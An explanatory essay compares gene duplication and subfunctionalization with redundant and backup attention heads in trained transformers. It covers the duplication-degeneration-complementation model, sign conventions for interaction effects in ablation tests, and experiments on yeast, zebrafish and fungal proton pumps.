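# Gene duplication, subfunctionalization and the divergence of redundant circuits in trained networks

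## Duplicate genes, attention heads and what removal tests show

Gene duplication copies a stretch of DNA containing a gene, so that an organism and its descendants carry the gene twice. It is a major source of new genes. The second copy is usually spare at first. Over many generations, one copy may decay or take on a new function, or the two may divide the original functions between them until the organism needs both, which biologists call subfunctionalization. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also contain parts with overlapping functions. Researchers have switched off components that performed a task and found that others, known as backup heads, took over. Whether such overlap arises and changes in networks as it does in genomes is an open question. Comparing the two requires some terms from each field and a test that applies to both.

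### Genes and their copies

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Its coding region specifies the protein's sequence. Its regulatory elements are short stretches of DNA, often near the coding region, where other proteins bind to control when, where and how strongly the gene is active. One gene may have several, such as one for the hindbrain and one for the limbs. Each separable part of a gene's function, such as its activity in one tissue, is called a subfunction. A mutation, or change in the DNA sequence, can destroy one regulatory element and leave the gene's other subfunctions intact, whereas a mutation in the coding region is more likely to damage all of them.

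Purifying selection removes harmful mutations because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Genetic drift, which is change in gene frequencies by chance, governs mutations that make little or no difference. *Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings* (2024) puts the initial frequency of a new single-gene duplicate at 1/(2Ne) in a species with two sets of chromosomes, where Ne is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly drift acts. If the duplicate is neutral, its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population equals this frequency. With an effective population of 10,000, that chance is one in 20,000, so nearly all neutral duplicates disappear by chance.

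Gene duplicates arise in several ways. When eggs and sperm form, misaligned chromosomes can exchange unequal segments, leaving one with two copies of a gene and the other with none. A cell can copy a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and insert it elsewhere in the genome, usually without the original's regulatory elements. Errors in cell division can also double the entire genome, as seems to have happened in an ancestor of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago.

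How a gene is duplicated affects the copy's chance of surviving. A gene duplicated alone has to work with single copies of its partners, whereas doubling the genome duplicates the partners too. Birchler and Yang (2022), in *The multiple fates of gene duplications*, report that genes whose products work in multi-part systems, such as genes that control other genes, tend to remain duplicated after a genome doubling but are scarce among small duplications. They take this as a sign that the balance between interacting products influences which copies survive. Some duplicates may therefore persist because they keep the amounts of these products in balance, without any change in what they do.

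Paralogs are genes in one genome that descend from the duplication of a single ancestral gene. Their most common fate, according to Birchler and Yang, is the loss of one copy. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* (2008) gives the classic explanation. One copy is free of purifying selection and accumulates mutations, which permanently disable it in the vast majority of cases. Rarely, a mutation gives it a useful function that the ancestral gene lacked, which is called neofunctionalization, and selection then preserves both copies. Both can also survive through subfunctionalization, which under the duplication-degeneration-complementation (DDC) model requires only neutral losses of function that happen to complement each other.

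These explanations assume that the products of the two copies do not interact, so a mutation in one copy does not affect the other's function. According to the same 2008 paper, all the major models up to then made this assumption. It matters for hidden dependencies because, where the products do interact, a decaying copy can interfere with the intact one.

### Transformers and how training shapes them

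A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a transformer each token position has a vector, a list of numbers, to which successive layers add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe this running total as the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer changes it in two moves:

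h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between token positions. A head computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads in twelve layers. A circuit is a subset of these components and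 their connections that together produce some behaviour.

All the matrices hold adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets them. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 costs about 3. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. In its simplest form the combined update is

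new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. If the slope is zero, only the shrinking remains. With ηλ at one part in 10,000, a weight to which the loss is indifferent falls to about 37% of its value in 10,000 steps.

Weight decay loosely resembles degenerative mutation, since both degrade whatever isn't maintained. But mutations occur regardless of their effect and selection then sorts them across a population, while gradient descent changes a single network and determines each change from its effect on the loss. Weight decay also shrinks useful and useless weights alike, by a predictable amount.

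### Redundancy and degeneracy

"Redundant" can describe where two parts came from or what they now do. Two parts are redundant by descent if one is a copy of the other or both are copies of a third. Parts can also come to have similar functions without copying, as unrelated enzymes in different organisms sometimes catalyse the same reaction. Biologists use "degeneracy" for unlike parts that can perform similar functions under some conditions and different functions under others. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) reserves "redundancy" for identical components with identical functions, and "degeneracy" for components whose functions partly overlap.

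Paralogs usually begin as identical copies but can come to overlap only partly as mutations accumulate. They still share a common descent, which comparing their sequences can often reveal.

Attention heads in a transformer trained in the ordinary way don't share an ancestor as duplicate genes do. Each head starts from separate random numbers, so if two end up doing similar work, that similarity arose during training. Their overlap is therefore closer to degeneracy than to redundancy by descent, even if the heads look alike. Redundancy by descent applies literally only when engineers copy trained parts within a network, as they sometimes do.

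Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw the comparison with biological degeneracy themselves in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model should produce D. They ran the task with tokens from different frequency bands in the training data, and an automatic search for the circuits responsible found 75. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections specific to one band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

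Repeated searches within a single frequency band also gave different circuits, so some of the variety comes from the search procedure, which has to select among connections that the model can individually do without. The experiment is good evidence that a network can perform one computation by several routes, but weaker evidence that it contains two distinct mechanisms, each able to replace the other. Establishing that requires removing parts both singly and together.

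### Three patterns of damage

Geneticists knock out a gene by deleting or disabling it. Researchers who study networks ablate a component by switching off its output, or by replacing that output with an average or with its value on some other text, and observe what changes. Makou and colleagues note that the choice of replacement can alter the result. A knocked-out gene is typically missing while the organism grows, whereas an ablation usually acts on a finished network whose weights stay fixed.

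Let d(A) be the damage from removing part A alone, d(B) the damage from removing B alone, and d(AB) the damage from removing both. Their interaction is

d(AB) − d(A) − d(B).

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction of two transformer components as the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone, with damage measured as the change in the model's output scores. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

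| Pattern | d(A) | d(B) | d(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: B does A's work if A is missing | 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.7 |
| Divided labour: A and B do separate work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One-way dependence: losing A disables B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the backup case, removing A does only 0.3 of damage because B makes up most of the loss, and removing B does none while A is present. Removing both does 2.0 of damage, so the interaction is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0 = +1.7. Under divided labour, each part contributes 1 regardless of the other, so the damages add and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Under one-way dependence, B cannot work without A, so removing A eliminates both contributions and does 2 of damage, while removing B alone does 1. Removing both does no more damage than removing A, so the interaction is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.

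Subfunctionalized copies are a case of divided labour. They descend from one gene and may still look alike, but each is indispensable for its share of the work, whereas a backup pair tolerates the loss of either member. Two fresh duplicates might show damage of 0 when either is removed alone and 2 when both are removed, an interaction of +2. If they later split the work evenly, removing either one causes damage of 1 and removing both still causes 2, so the interaction falls to 0. The organism functions as before, but it is no longer protected against the loss of a single copy.

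An interaction of zero does not establish subfunctionalization, however, because two unrelated genes with unrelated jobs give the same result. Establishing subfunctionalization also requires separate evidence that one ancestral gene once did both jobs. In a network, the corresponding evidence would come from earlier in training.

Single removals are even worse at finding backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activity, in the output's sensitivity to it, and in the effect of removing it alone. Only removing the part it backs up distinguishes the two. Testing all pairs is laborious because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and yeast, with some 6,000 genes, has about 18 million gene pairs. Their method avoids the full search by removing a known set of components once and then testing every other component against that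 background, but it requires knowing which set to remove.

Fields, and even individual papers, use different sign conventions for interactions. Geneticists often measure fitness, which falls as damage rises. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, give the additive formula as the double mutant's fitness minus the sum of the single mutants' fitnesses, with the unmutated organism set at zero. By this formula, the interaction in the backup example is −1.7, so geneticists treat negative interactions as an indication of redundancy. In the extreme case, synthetic lethality, each single mutant is viable but the double mutant dies (*Genetic interaction networks*).

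*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, applies the joint-minus-sum formula to ablation effects but labels a negative value redundancy, on the ground that the two removals do overlapping harm. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect of ablating attention heads and selected feed-forward components fell short of the sum by 1.806, about 24%. This is one unreplicated measurement, and on the definitions used here it does not indicate a backup. A shortfall is expected when parts work in series. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined 36 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in which one head relies on positional information from the other. All the interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. The interaction is the same whichever part comes first, so its sign alone cannot show which one depends on the other.

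The scale of measurement can also create an interaction or hide one. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (2025) uses the term neutrality function for the rule that predicts the joint effect of two mutations that do not interact. If two mutations each independently halve the size of a yeast colony, together they should leave a quarter of it. The damage is then 0.5 for each mutation and 0.75 for both, so the additive formula gives an interaction of −0.25 although neither mutation alters the effect of the other. Taking logarithms of colony size first removes the discrepancy. Lethal mutations cause a different problem because damage cannot exceed death. If two subfunctionalized genes are both essential and death counts as damage of 1, losing either gene or both gives damage of 1, and the resulting interaction of −1 looks like dependence.

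The choice of formula matters more for larger groups. The original studies of three-gene interactions in yeast used a formula that mixed additive and multiplicative scales. When Chitra and colleagues reanalysed 7,957 of these interactions with a consistently multiplicative formula, 12% changed sign.

These tests describe a system only as it is when tested. The cases from genetics, simulated evolution and language models are needed to answer two questions about how it changes. The first is whether redundancy leads to new functions, meaning that a spare gene or component, freed from some of its work, comes to do something that the system could not do before and would not have come to do without the spare. The second is whether redundancy leaves hidden dependencies. A system that once tolerated the loss of either part may come to need both, or it may rely on a part whose removal, tested alone,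 appears to have no effect.

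## How two copies of a gene split one function by random loss

### Why so many duplicates survive

On the classical account given earlier, most duplicate pairs should soon lose one copy to disabling mutations. Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999), in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*, compared this expectation with the number of duplicates that survive. Let u be the chance per generation that a mutation disables a given copy. If the population is small enough for such mutations to behave as neutral, the chance that one of the two copies has decayed after t generations is about

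1 − e^(−2ut).

If u is one in a million, this comes to 86% after one million generations and 99.8% after three million. Neofunctionalization would have to happen first to preserve both copies.

Lineages that doubled their whole genomes have kept far more duplicates than the formula predicts. Some groups of fish still have 30–75% of their duplicated protein-coding genes working after 50 to 100 million years. The clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half for 30 million years, and maize has kept 72% for 11 million. For a fish with a generation time of five years, 50 million years is ten million generations, after which the formula predicts about two intact pairs in a billion.

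Slow decay does not seem to explain the surviving pairs either. In the frog, purifying selection acts on both copies. Fish populations contain few broken versions of the surviving duplicates, though ongoing decay should produce many. New functions could explain the survivors if they evolved often enough, but Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most surviving copies had acquired one.

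They traced the problem to the assumption that a gene has a single function, which it either keeps or loses. The fruit fly gene *cut* does not fit this assumption. Its regulatory region is 120,000 DNA bases long, and mutations there fall into five classes that affect the gene's activity differently across tissues.

### Duplication, degeneration and complementation

The three steps of the DDC model are duplication, degeneration and complementation. For example, a gene may have two regulatory elements, one for the fin bud and one for certain neurons.

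1. **Duplication.** The organism acquires a second copy of the gene together with both elements. Force and colleagues concentrated on duplications of whole chromosomes or genomes, since a smaller duplication may leave some elements behind.
2. **Degeneration.** A mutation destroys the neuron element of copy A. Copy B is still active in the neurons, so the organism is no worse off, and genetic drift can carry the mutation through the population. From then on the neurons depend on copy B.
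3. **Complementation.** A mutation destroys the fin-bud element of copy B. This too is harmless, because copy A is still active there. The organism now needs copy A for its fins and copy B for its neurons, and purifying selection preserves both.

The last step can instead leave copy A with no function, in which case it decays. This happens if copy A loses its fin-bud element, or a mutation disables its coding region, before copy B loses anything. Both outcomes result entirely from losses, and chance determines which copy loses what, and when.

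This may have happened in zebrafish to *engrailed*, a family of genes active in the developing embryo. Four-limbed vertebrates have two of these genes, *En1* and *En2*, and zebrafish have four. Force and colleagues compared the sequences and found that two of the zebrafish genes, *eng1* and *eng1b*, correspond to *En1*. Each also lies near a copy of the same neighbouring gene, which suggests that a large piece of chromosome was duplicated, probably when the whole genome doubled in an ancestor of the zebrafish.

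In zebrafish embryos about a day old, *eng1* is active in the pectoral fin bud, and *eng1b* is active in a specific set of neurons in the hindbrain and spinal cord. In mice and chickens, the single *En1* gene is active in both places. The simplest explanation is that the ancestral gene was also active in both, and that each zebrafish copy lost its activity in one of them. If one of the copies had instead gained its site as a new function, it would be a coincidence that the mouse and chicken genes are active there too.

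Force and colleagues claimed only that the case was consistent with their model. A definitive test would require identifying the regulatory elements in zebrafish and in fish whose lineage split off before the duplication. A gene's activity in a tissue also doesn't show that the tissue needs the gene. Showing that requires removal experiments like those described earlier.

A gene with more than two elements can remain partly redundant after the organism has come to need both copies. Force and colleagues calculate that if the gene starts with more than five elements, the copies will on average have divided fewer than half of them by that point. The rest stay duplicated until a mutation removes one version. If each version of an element fails on average once in ten million years, half of the elements still duplicated will become single within about 3.5 million years. While some elements remain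 duplicated, removing one copy of the gene damages some tissues but not those where the other copy still serves as a backup.

Some of this overlap can last indefinitely. Regulatory elements often share stretches of DNA, so one mutation disables several subfunctions. Suppose subfunction 2 uses DNA that subfunctions 1 and 3 also need. If copy A has lost subfunction 1 and copy B has lost subfunction 3, copy A must keep the shared DNA for subfunction 3 and copy B must keep it for subfunction 1. Both copies therefore keep subfunction 2, although selection never favoured a backup for it. *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans* (2026) describes a related idea for proteins, in which both copies keep a shared function because losing it would also disrupt functions that only one of them performs.

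### The odds of a split

Force and colleagues calculated how often the neutral route should succeed. Let u_r be the rate at which mutations destroy one regulatory element and u_c the rate at which they disable one coding region. A larger population produces more neutral mutations, but each is proportionally less likely to spread to every member. These effects cancel, so neutral losses become universal at the same rate as they arise in a single gene copy. The calculation then depends only on which part fails next.

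With two copies of a gene that has two elements, four elements and two coding regions can fail. The chance that the first failure hits an element is

4u_r / (4u_r + 2u_c) = 2u_r / (2u_r + u_c).

Suppose it hits the neuron element of copy A. Copy B's neuron element and coding region are now essential, and selection removes any mutation that disables them. Three harmless failures remain possible. Copy A can lose its fin-bud element, at rate u_r, or its coding region, at rate u_c, and either loss finishes it off. Or copy B can lose its fin-bud element, at rate u_r, which completes the division. The chance that this last failure comes first is u_r / (2u_r + u_c). Multiplying the two chances gives

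P = 2u_r² / (2u_r + u_c)².

If elements and coding regions fail at the same rate, P is 2/9, or about 22%. If coding regions never fail, P is 1/2, because the second loss is equally likely to fall on either copy's fin-bud element. The formula is the two-element case of the general one in Force and colleagues. Ward and Durrett (2004) derive the same expression in *Subfunctionalization*.

Subfunctionalization becomes more likely when each copy has more elements. With three elements and equal rates, the first failure hits an element with probability 3/4. The next loss is a complementary element in the other copy with probability 2/5, which contributes 3/4 × 2/5 = 0.30. The first copy could instead lose a second element, also with probability 2/5, and still have one left. The other copy then loses its version of that remaining element with probability 1/3, which adds 3/4 × 2/5 × 1/3 = 0.10. The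 total is 0.40. The general formula gives the following probabilities of subfunctionalization.

| Elements per gene | u_r one-tenth of u_c | u_r equal to u_c | u_c zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.998 |

Part of the improvement comes from having more elements, which give mutations a larger target. Let x be the share of a gene's disabling mutations that hit an element and spare the coding region. With two elements, P equals x²/2, and it approaches x² as the number of elements grows. Dividing the same regulatory target into many independent elements instead of two can therefore at most double P. *Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings* gives the chance for a gene with f functions as 1 − 0.5^(f−1), which matches the last column of the table. This formula leaves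 out damage to the coding region, so it gives an upper limit.

The result depends heavily on how often elements fail compared with coding regions, and the sources disagree about this ratio. Durrett and Popovic (2009), in *Degenerate Diffusions Arising from Gene Duplication Models*, note that a regulatory protein's binding site is about ten DNA bases long, while a coding region has several hundred. If coding regions fail 30 times as often as elements, P for two elements is only 1/512. Force and colleagues expected elements to fail much more often, because regulatory regions can be large and complex and because mobile DNA inserted near genes can disable elements. They accepted that measurements could prove them wrong. A 10% chance of preservation requires x to be at least about 0.3, and a 50% chance requires about 0.7. If the real value of x is much lower, the model as they calculated it cannot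 account for most surviving duplicates.

Partial losses can also make both copies necessary. *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates* (Hahn, 2009) gives the example of an organism that needs 100 units of an enzyme. At first, each copy can make all 100. If mutations reduce each copy's output to 50, the organism needs both, although they do the same work in the same tissues. This quantitative form of subfunctionalization doesn't require separate elements. *The probability of duplicate gene preservation by subfunctionalization* (Lynch and Force, 2000) found that even a moderate proportion of partial losses greatly raises the chance that both copies survive.

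### Population size and linkage

The calculation so far assumes that each loss spreads to the whole population before the next one occurs. Lynch and Force simulated what happens when this assumption fails. According to Durrett and Popovic's summary of the simulations, the probability of subfunctionalization stayed at the formula's value up to a population of about 10,000 and then fell rapidly towards zero. Lynch and Force concluded that neutral division could preserve an appreciable share of duplicates if the long-term effective population size was around 100,000 or less, especially for genes with more than two subfunctions.

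One reason is how long drift takes. *The limits of subfunctionalization* points out that the number of generations a neutral mutation needs to spread through a population is roughly equal to the population's size. At a rate of one disabling mutation per 100,000 generations, a copy in a population of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of another disabling mutation while its first one spreads. In a population of a million, it would get about ten on average, so a half-degraded copy would usually lose its remaining functions long before it could spread to the whole population.

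Having two half-working genes also carries a small disadvantage that matters in large populations. In Ward and Durrett's equations for copies on the same chromosome, a chromosome with one intact gene and one dead copy fails if it loses its single working coding region or either of that gene's two elements, so harmful mutations occur at a rate of u_c + 2u_r. A subfunctionalized chromosome depends on two coding regions and two elements, so its rate is 2u_c + 2u_r. The difference, u_c, acts like weak selection against the divided pair. In a small population, drift overwhelms this effect. In a very large one, the effect accumulates over generations, and in the equations one copy is always lost. With u_c at one in 100,000, the changeover should come at a population of around 100,000, in line with Lynch and Force's estimate.

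Linkage, meaning how close together the copies lie, affects how steeply the odds of a split fall. Copies side by side on a chromosome are inherited together, while copies on different chromosomes are reshuffled in every generation. Reshuffling can bring together two damaged copies that lack the same element, which is not a viable combination. Ward and Durrett simulated both arrangements with equal loss rates and with mutations ten times as frequent as in a typical gene, so a population of 10,000 in their runs corresponds to about 100,000 in nature. At that size, their fitted curves give a probability of a split of about 9% for linked copies and 0.2% for unlinked ones in organisms with two sets of chromosomes. For small populations, both probabilities are close to 2/9.

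Durrett and Popovic later proved that for unlinked copies, the probability of subfunctionalization falls exponentially as the population grows. Their proof covers organisms with a single set of chromosomes, which behaved similarly in the simulations. It assumes a constant population size, mutations that give no advantage, and a duplicate that every individual already carries. Real populations may not meet these conditions. Fruit fly populations rise and fall with the seasons, and a doubled genome begins in one individual, so its genes may divide their functions while its descendants are still few. Durrett and Popovic concluded that in a species with a large population, subfunctionalization depends on selection or on the population's history.

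Selection on gene dosage, the amount of product that a gene's copies supply, could provide such help. Losing one copy after a genome doubling upsets the balance between interacting products, so selection at first opposes both the loss of a copy and the division of functions between copies. *Dosage balance acts as a time-dependent selective barrier to subfunctionalization* (2023) adds this effect to a model of neutral losses. The effect delays subfunctionalization but eventually increases the share of gene pairs that undergo it, apparently because fewer copies disappear in the meantime. The model also reverses the usual effect of population size. In larger populations, subfunctionalization starts later but eventually occurs in more pairs, because selection for balance is more effective.

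Comparisons between species haven't settled the matter. Hahn cites one study that found more retained duplicates in mice than in humans. Humans have smaller populations, so this result fits preservation by beneficial mutations. Another study found more in eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, than in prokaryotes such as bacteria, whose populations are much larger. That result fits the DDC model, but the two groups differ in so many other ways that population size may not be the cause.

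### Rival explanations

Duplicates can survive for other reasons, and Hahn describes what a geneticist would expect to see under each. The table compares the main explanations with neutral division.

| Explanation | Why both copies survive | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral division (DDC) | Each copy has lost something that the other retains | Together the copies do what the ancestral gene did, and no more |
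| Neofunctionalization | One copy gains a useful function and the other keeps the old one | A function that the ancestral gene lacked, often with faster change in one copy |
| Escape from adaptive conflict | Each copy improves at one of two jobs that a single gene could not improve together | Each copy outperforms the ancestral gene at its own job, and both show signs of selection |
| Dosage | The organism benefits from more of the product | Nearly identical copies, with selection favouring the duplication itself |
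| Robustness | Each copy protects against the failure of the other | Both copies keep all the original functions |

Neofunctionalization requires a duplicated gene to gain a new function before mutations inactivate it, a process researchers have now observed directly. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) examines the geneticist Susumu Ohno's influential 1970 argument that duplication frees a gene to evolve. In the experiment, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein through several rounds of mutation and selection. Populations with two copies tolerated mutations better, became more diverse and accumulated combinations of key beneficial mutations earlier. However, their fluorescence did not evolve faster, possibly because mutations soon inactivated one of the copies. The result supports Ohno's premise that a spare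 copy relaxes selection, but not the expectation that this speeds up the evolution of new traits. Because the experiment covered only several rounds in the laboratory, it provides little evidence about rare events over millions of years.

Escape from adaptive conflict is the hardest alternative to distinguish from neutral division, because both leave the copies with different parts of the ancestral function. In adaptive conflict, the ancestral gene already had two functions, and any change that improved one made the other worse. Some eye lens proteins, for example, descend from a protein that also worked as a metabolic enzyme. After duplication, selection can adapt each copy to one function. To distinguish this from neutral loss, researchers need to measure how well the ancestral gene performed, usually by studying a relative that still has a single copy.

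Selection for dosage probably explains the extra copies of the human gene for salivary amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Populations with starchy diets have more copies on average, and people with more copies tend to make more of the enzyme. Force and colleagues doubted that dosage could explain why tetraploid fish and frogs have kept both copies of certain enzyme genes. For most of these genes, at least one related tetraploid species has lost a copy and evidently manages without it.

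In theory, selection for robustness is weak. A backup copy of a gene helps only when a mutation has disabled the other copy, so its advantage is about as small as the mutation rate. Robustness is therefore an unlikely reason for a pair to survive, but a pair that survives for another reason can still protect the organism. This means the existence of a backup is poor evidence that selection favoured having one.

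Hahn mainly warns against inferring the mechanism from the outcome. Subfunctionalization describes how two genes now differ, whereas DDC is one explanation of how they came to differ. Complementary activity, as in the zebrafish *engrailed* genes, supports subfunctionalization but doesn't establish that DDC produced it. Showing that neutral losses were responsible would also require evidence that selection didn't drive the change, and statistical tests often miss past selection. Signs of selection don't establish that a copy gained a new function either, because escape from adaptive conflict also leaves them. A difference in how fast two copies evolve is ambiguous too, since a copy that keeps less of the original function may be freer to change.

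The problem is worse for older pairs. Once an organism needs both copies, each evolves like any other gene and can acquire new functions that had no part in its survival. Force and colleagues saw this as a benefit of neutral division, which keeps both copies available for longer. Rastogi and Liberles (2005), in *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization*, reach a similar view from simulated proteins. A pair with a new function today may therefore have been preserved by earlier losses. Hahn recommends studying duplicates in their first few million years, and in 2009 found no clear evidence that any one outcome or mechanism predominated.

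Repeated genome doublings allow a different kind of test, because if the first doubling leads to subfunctionalization, each surviving gene enters the next with fewer subfunctions and is less likely to survive in duplicate again. Force and colleagues checked this prediction against the Hox genes, which lay out the body from head to tail. After the first doubling, early in vertebrate history, 11 of 14 pairs survived (79%). After the second, the lineage leading to mice kept 16 of 25 (64%), and after a third, the lineage leading to zebrafish kept 13 of 45 (29%). The decline fits the prediction, but the comparison assumes that every pair still present at the next doubling was already safe from loss. If the intervals between doublings differed, the pairs had different amounts of time to decay.

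### Constructive neutral evolution and the ratchet

In 1999, the same year as Force and colleagues, Stoltzfus independently proposed in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* that neutral losses could preserve duplicates. Stoltzfus treated this as one case of a more general process in which a system comes to depend on more parts without working any better. "Constructive" refers only to an increase in the number of parts and interactions whose removal would reduce fitness. A new duplicate adds nothing to this number until subfunctionalization makes the loss of either copy harmful.

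Stoltzfus identifies three ingredients, and duplicate genes have all of them. The system starts with excess capacity, in this case the second copy. Mutation is biased, since changes that reduce a gene's activity are much more common than those that increase it. Finally, the effect of one mutation depends on others. Copy A can lose its neuron element harmlessly only while copy B has a working one, and after that the same loss in copy B would be harmful.

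Unusually for an evolutionary explanation, the remedy exists before the defect. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, call this pre-suppression. If the defect appeared first, it would be harmful, and selection would probably remove it before a remedy evolved. With the remedy already present, the defect is neutral and can spread, and the organism needs the remedy only after that happens.

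Stoltzfus's example of scrambled genes in ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, shows how bias gives such a process direction. Ciliates keep a reserve copy of their genome in one nucleus and build a working copy in another by cutting out unwanted DNA and joining the remaining segments. The joining mechanism can also put segments back in order, so a rearrangement in the reserve copy does no harm. Eight segments have 5,160,960 possible arrangements, counting both order and orientation, and only one is unscrambled. A gene that changes at random will almost certainly leave that arrangement and is unlikely to return to it. The cell then needs the mechanism that restores the order.

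Losses in duplicate genes act as a ratchet for a similar reason. Many different mutations can destroy a regulatory element, including a deletion of the whole stretch, but few can restore it. One copy would have to regain everything it has lost before the other could safely disappear. That takes one repair if the copies have split two elements between them, and five if they have evenly split ten. Until then, purifying selection removes any mutation that disables the other copy. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit describe the ratchet as probabilistic because any step can be reversed, but a further loss is more likely.

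Laboratory evidence now supports the wider process of constructive neutral evolution. In *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024) duplicated the gene for an enzyme that works as a pair of identical molecules, then let the copies evolve to test whether they could come to depend on each other without any adaptive change. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit regard the work as an experimental demonstration of the process.

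The bias towards loss also drives the complete decay of one copy, which returns the organism to a single gene and is just as hard to undo, so the bias does not by itself favour dependence on both copies. With two elements and equal loss rates, seven out of nine duplicate pairs in a small population lose one copy completely. The bias explains why a division of labour lasts once it has arisen, but the chance that it arises depends on the gene's structure, the mutation rates and the size of the population.

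## Gene pairs that divided a function, depend on each other or act as backups

### Testing a pair against its single relative

Researchers can use baker's yeast to find out what a gene did before it was copied. The yeast's ancestor had about 5,000 genes when its genome doubled, and 544 of the resulting pairs survive. Yeasts that branched off before the doubling still have a single gene where baker's yeast has two. Researchers delete one copy in baker's yeast, insert the relative's single gene and see whether the cell recovers, then repeat the test for the other copy. If the single gene makes up for the loss of each copy, the ancestral gene probably did both jobs.

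An early version of this test used several pairs that looked like the best candidates for neofunctionalization, but in each pair, both copies performed part of what the unduplicated gene already did. Marshall, Montealegre and colleagues (2013), in *Alternative Splicing and Subfunctionalization Generates Functional Diversity in Fungal Proteomes*, examined one pair, *SKI7* and *HBS1*, in more detail. Both genes help the cell when ribosomes, which build proteins, stall on a faulty RNA message. Ski7 acts when a ribosome reaches the end of a message that has no stop signal, and Hbs1 acts when it gets stuck partway along. Deleting either gene alone doesn't slow growth, so the team used strains that a second mutation had already weakened. The single gene from the yeast *Lachancea kluyveri* rescued both strains.

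That gene makes two proteins. Before translating an RNA transcript, a cell can cut out a segment and join the ends. It can cut this gene's transcript at either of two places, giving a long protein or a short one. Marshall and colleagues built versions of the gene that could make only one of them. The long protein made up for the loss of *SKI7* but not *HBS1*, and the short one did the reverse. Subfunctions can therefore be alternative products of one gene as well as sites of activity. In baker's yeast, each copy has kept one product and lost the other. The same gene was duplicated independently in fission yeasts, where the sequences indicate a very similar split.

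*L. kluyveri* has been evolving for as long as baker's yeast since the two lineages separated, so its gene may differ from the ancestral one. This matters little here, because many distantly related fungi also get two products from a single *SKI7/HBS1* gene. But the test can't show whether the losses were neutral, and its results don't always support subfunctionalization. For *HRR25*, which encodes a signalling enzyme, most species descended from the yeast whose genome doubled have one copy that can replace the baker's yeast gene and another that can't and seems to be slowly decaying.

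### The fungal proton pump

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, reconstructed ancestral proteins of the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes to make compartments of the cell acidic. The pump includes a ring that animals and most other eukaryotes build from two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi also use Vma11, a paralog of Vma3, and their pump fails if any of the three is missing.

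The team compared 139 present-day sequences and inferred the most probable sequence of the protein that existed before the Vma3 and Vma11 genes separated. They also inferred the sequences of its two descendants in the last common ancestor of fungi, about 800 million years ago. They made genes for these proteins and put them into baker's yeast that lacked its own versions. Without a working pump, the yeast can't grow on a medium rich in calcium.

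| Ancestral protein added | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 | Yeast lacking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein from before the duplication | Grows | Grows | Grows partly |
| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | Needs early Vma11 for full growth |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | Needs early Vma3 for full growth |

Each protein in the ring binds its neighbours through specific surfaces. Finnigan and colleagues fused each ancestral protein to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed its place in the ring. The protein from before the duplication worked on either side. Early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. Each had lost the ability to fill a position that the other could still fill, so a complete ring required both.

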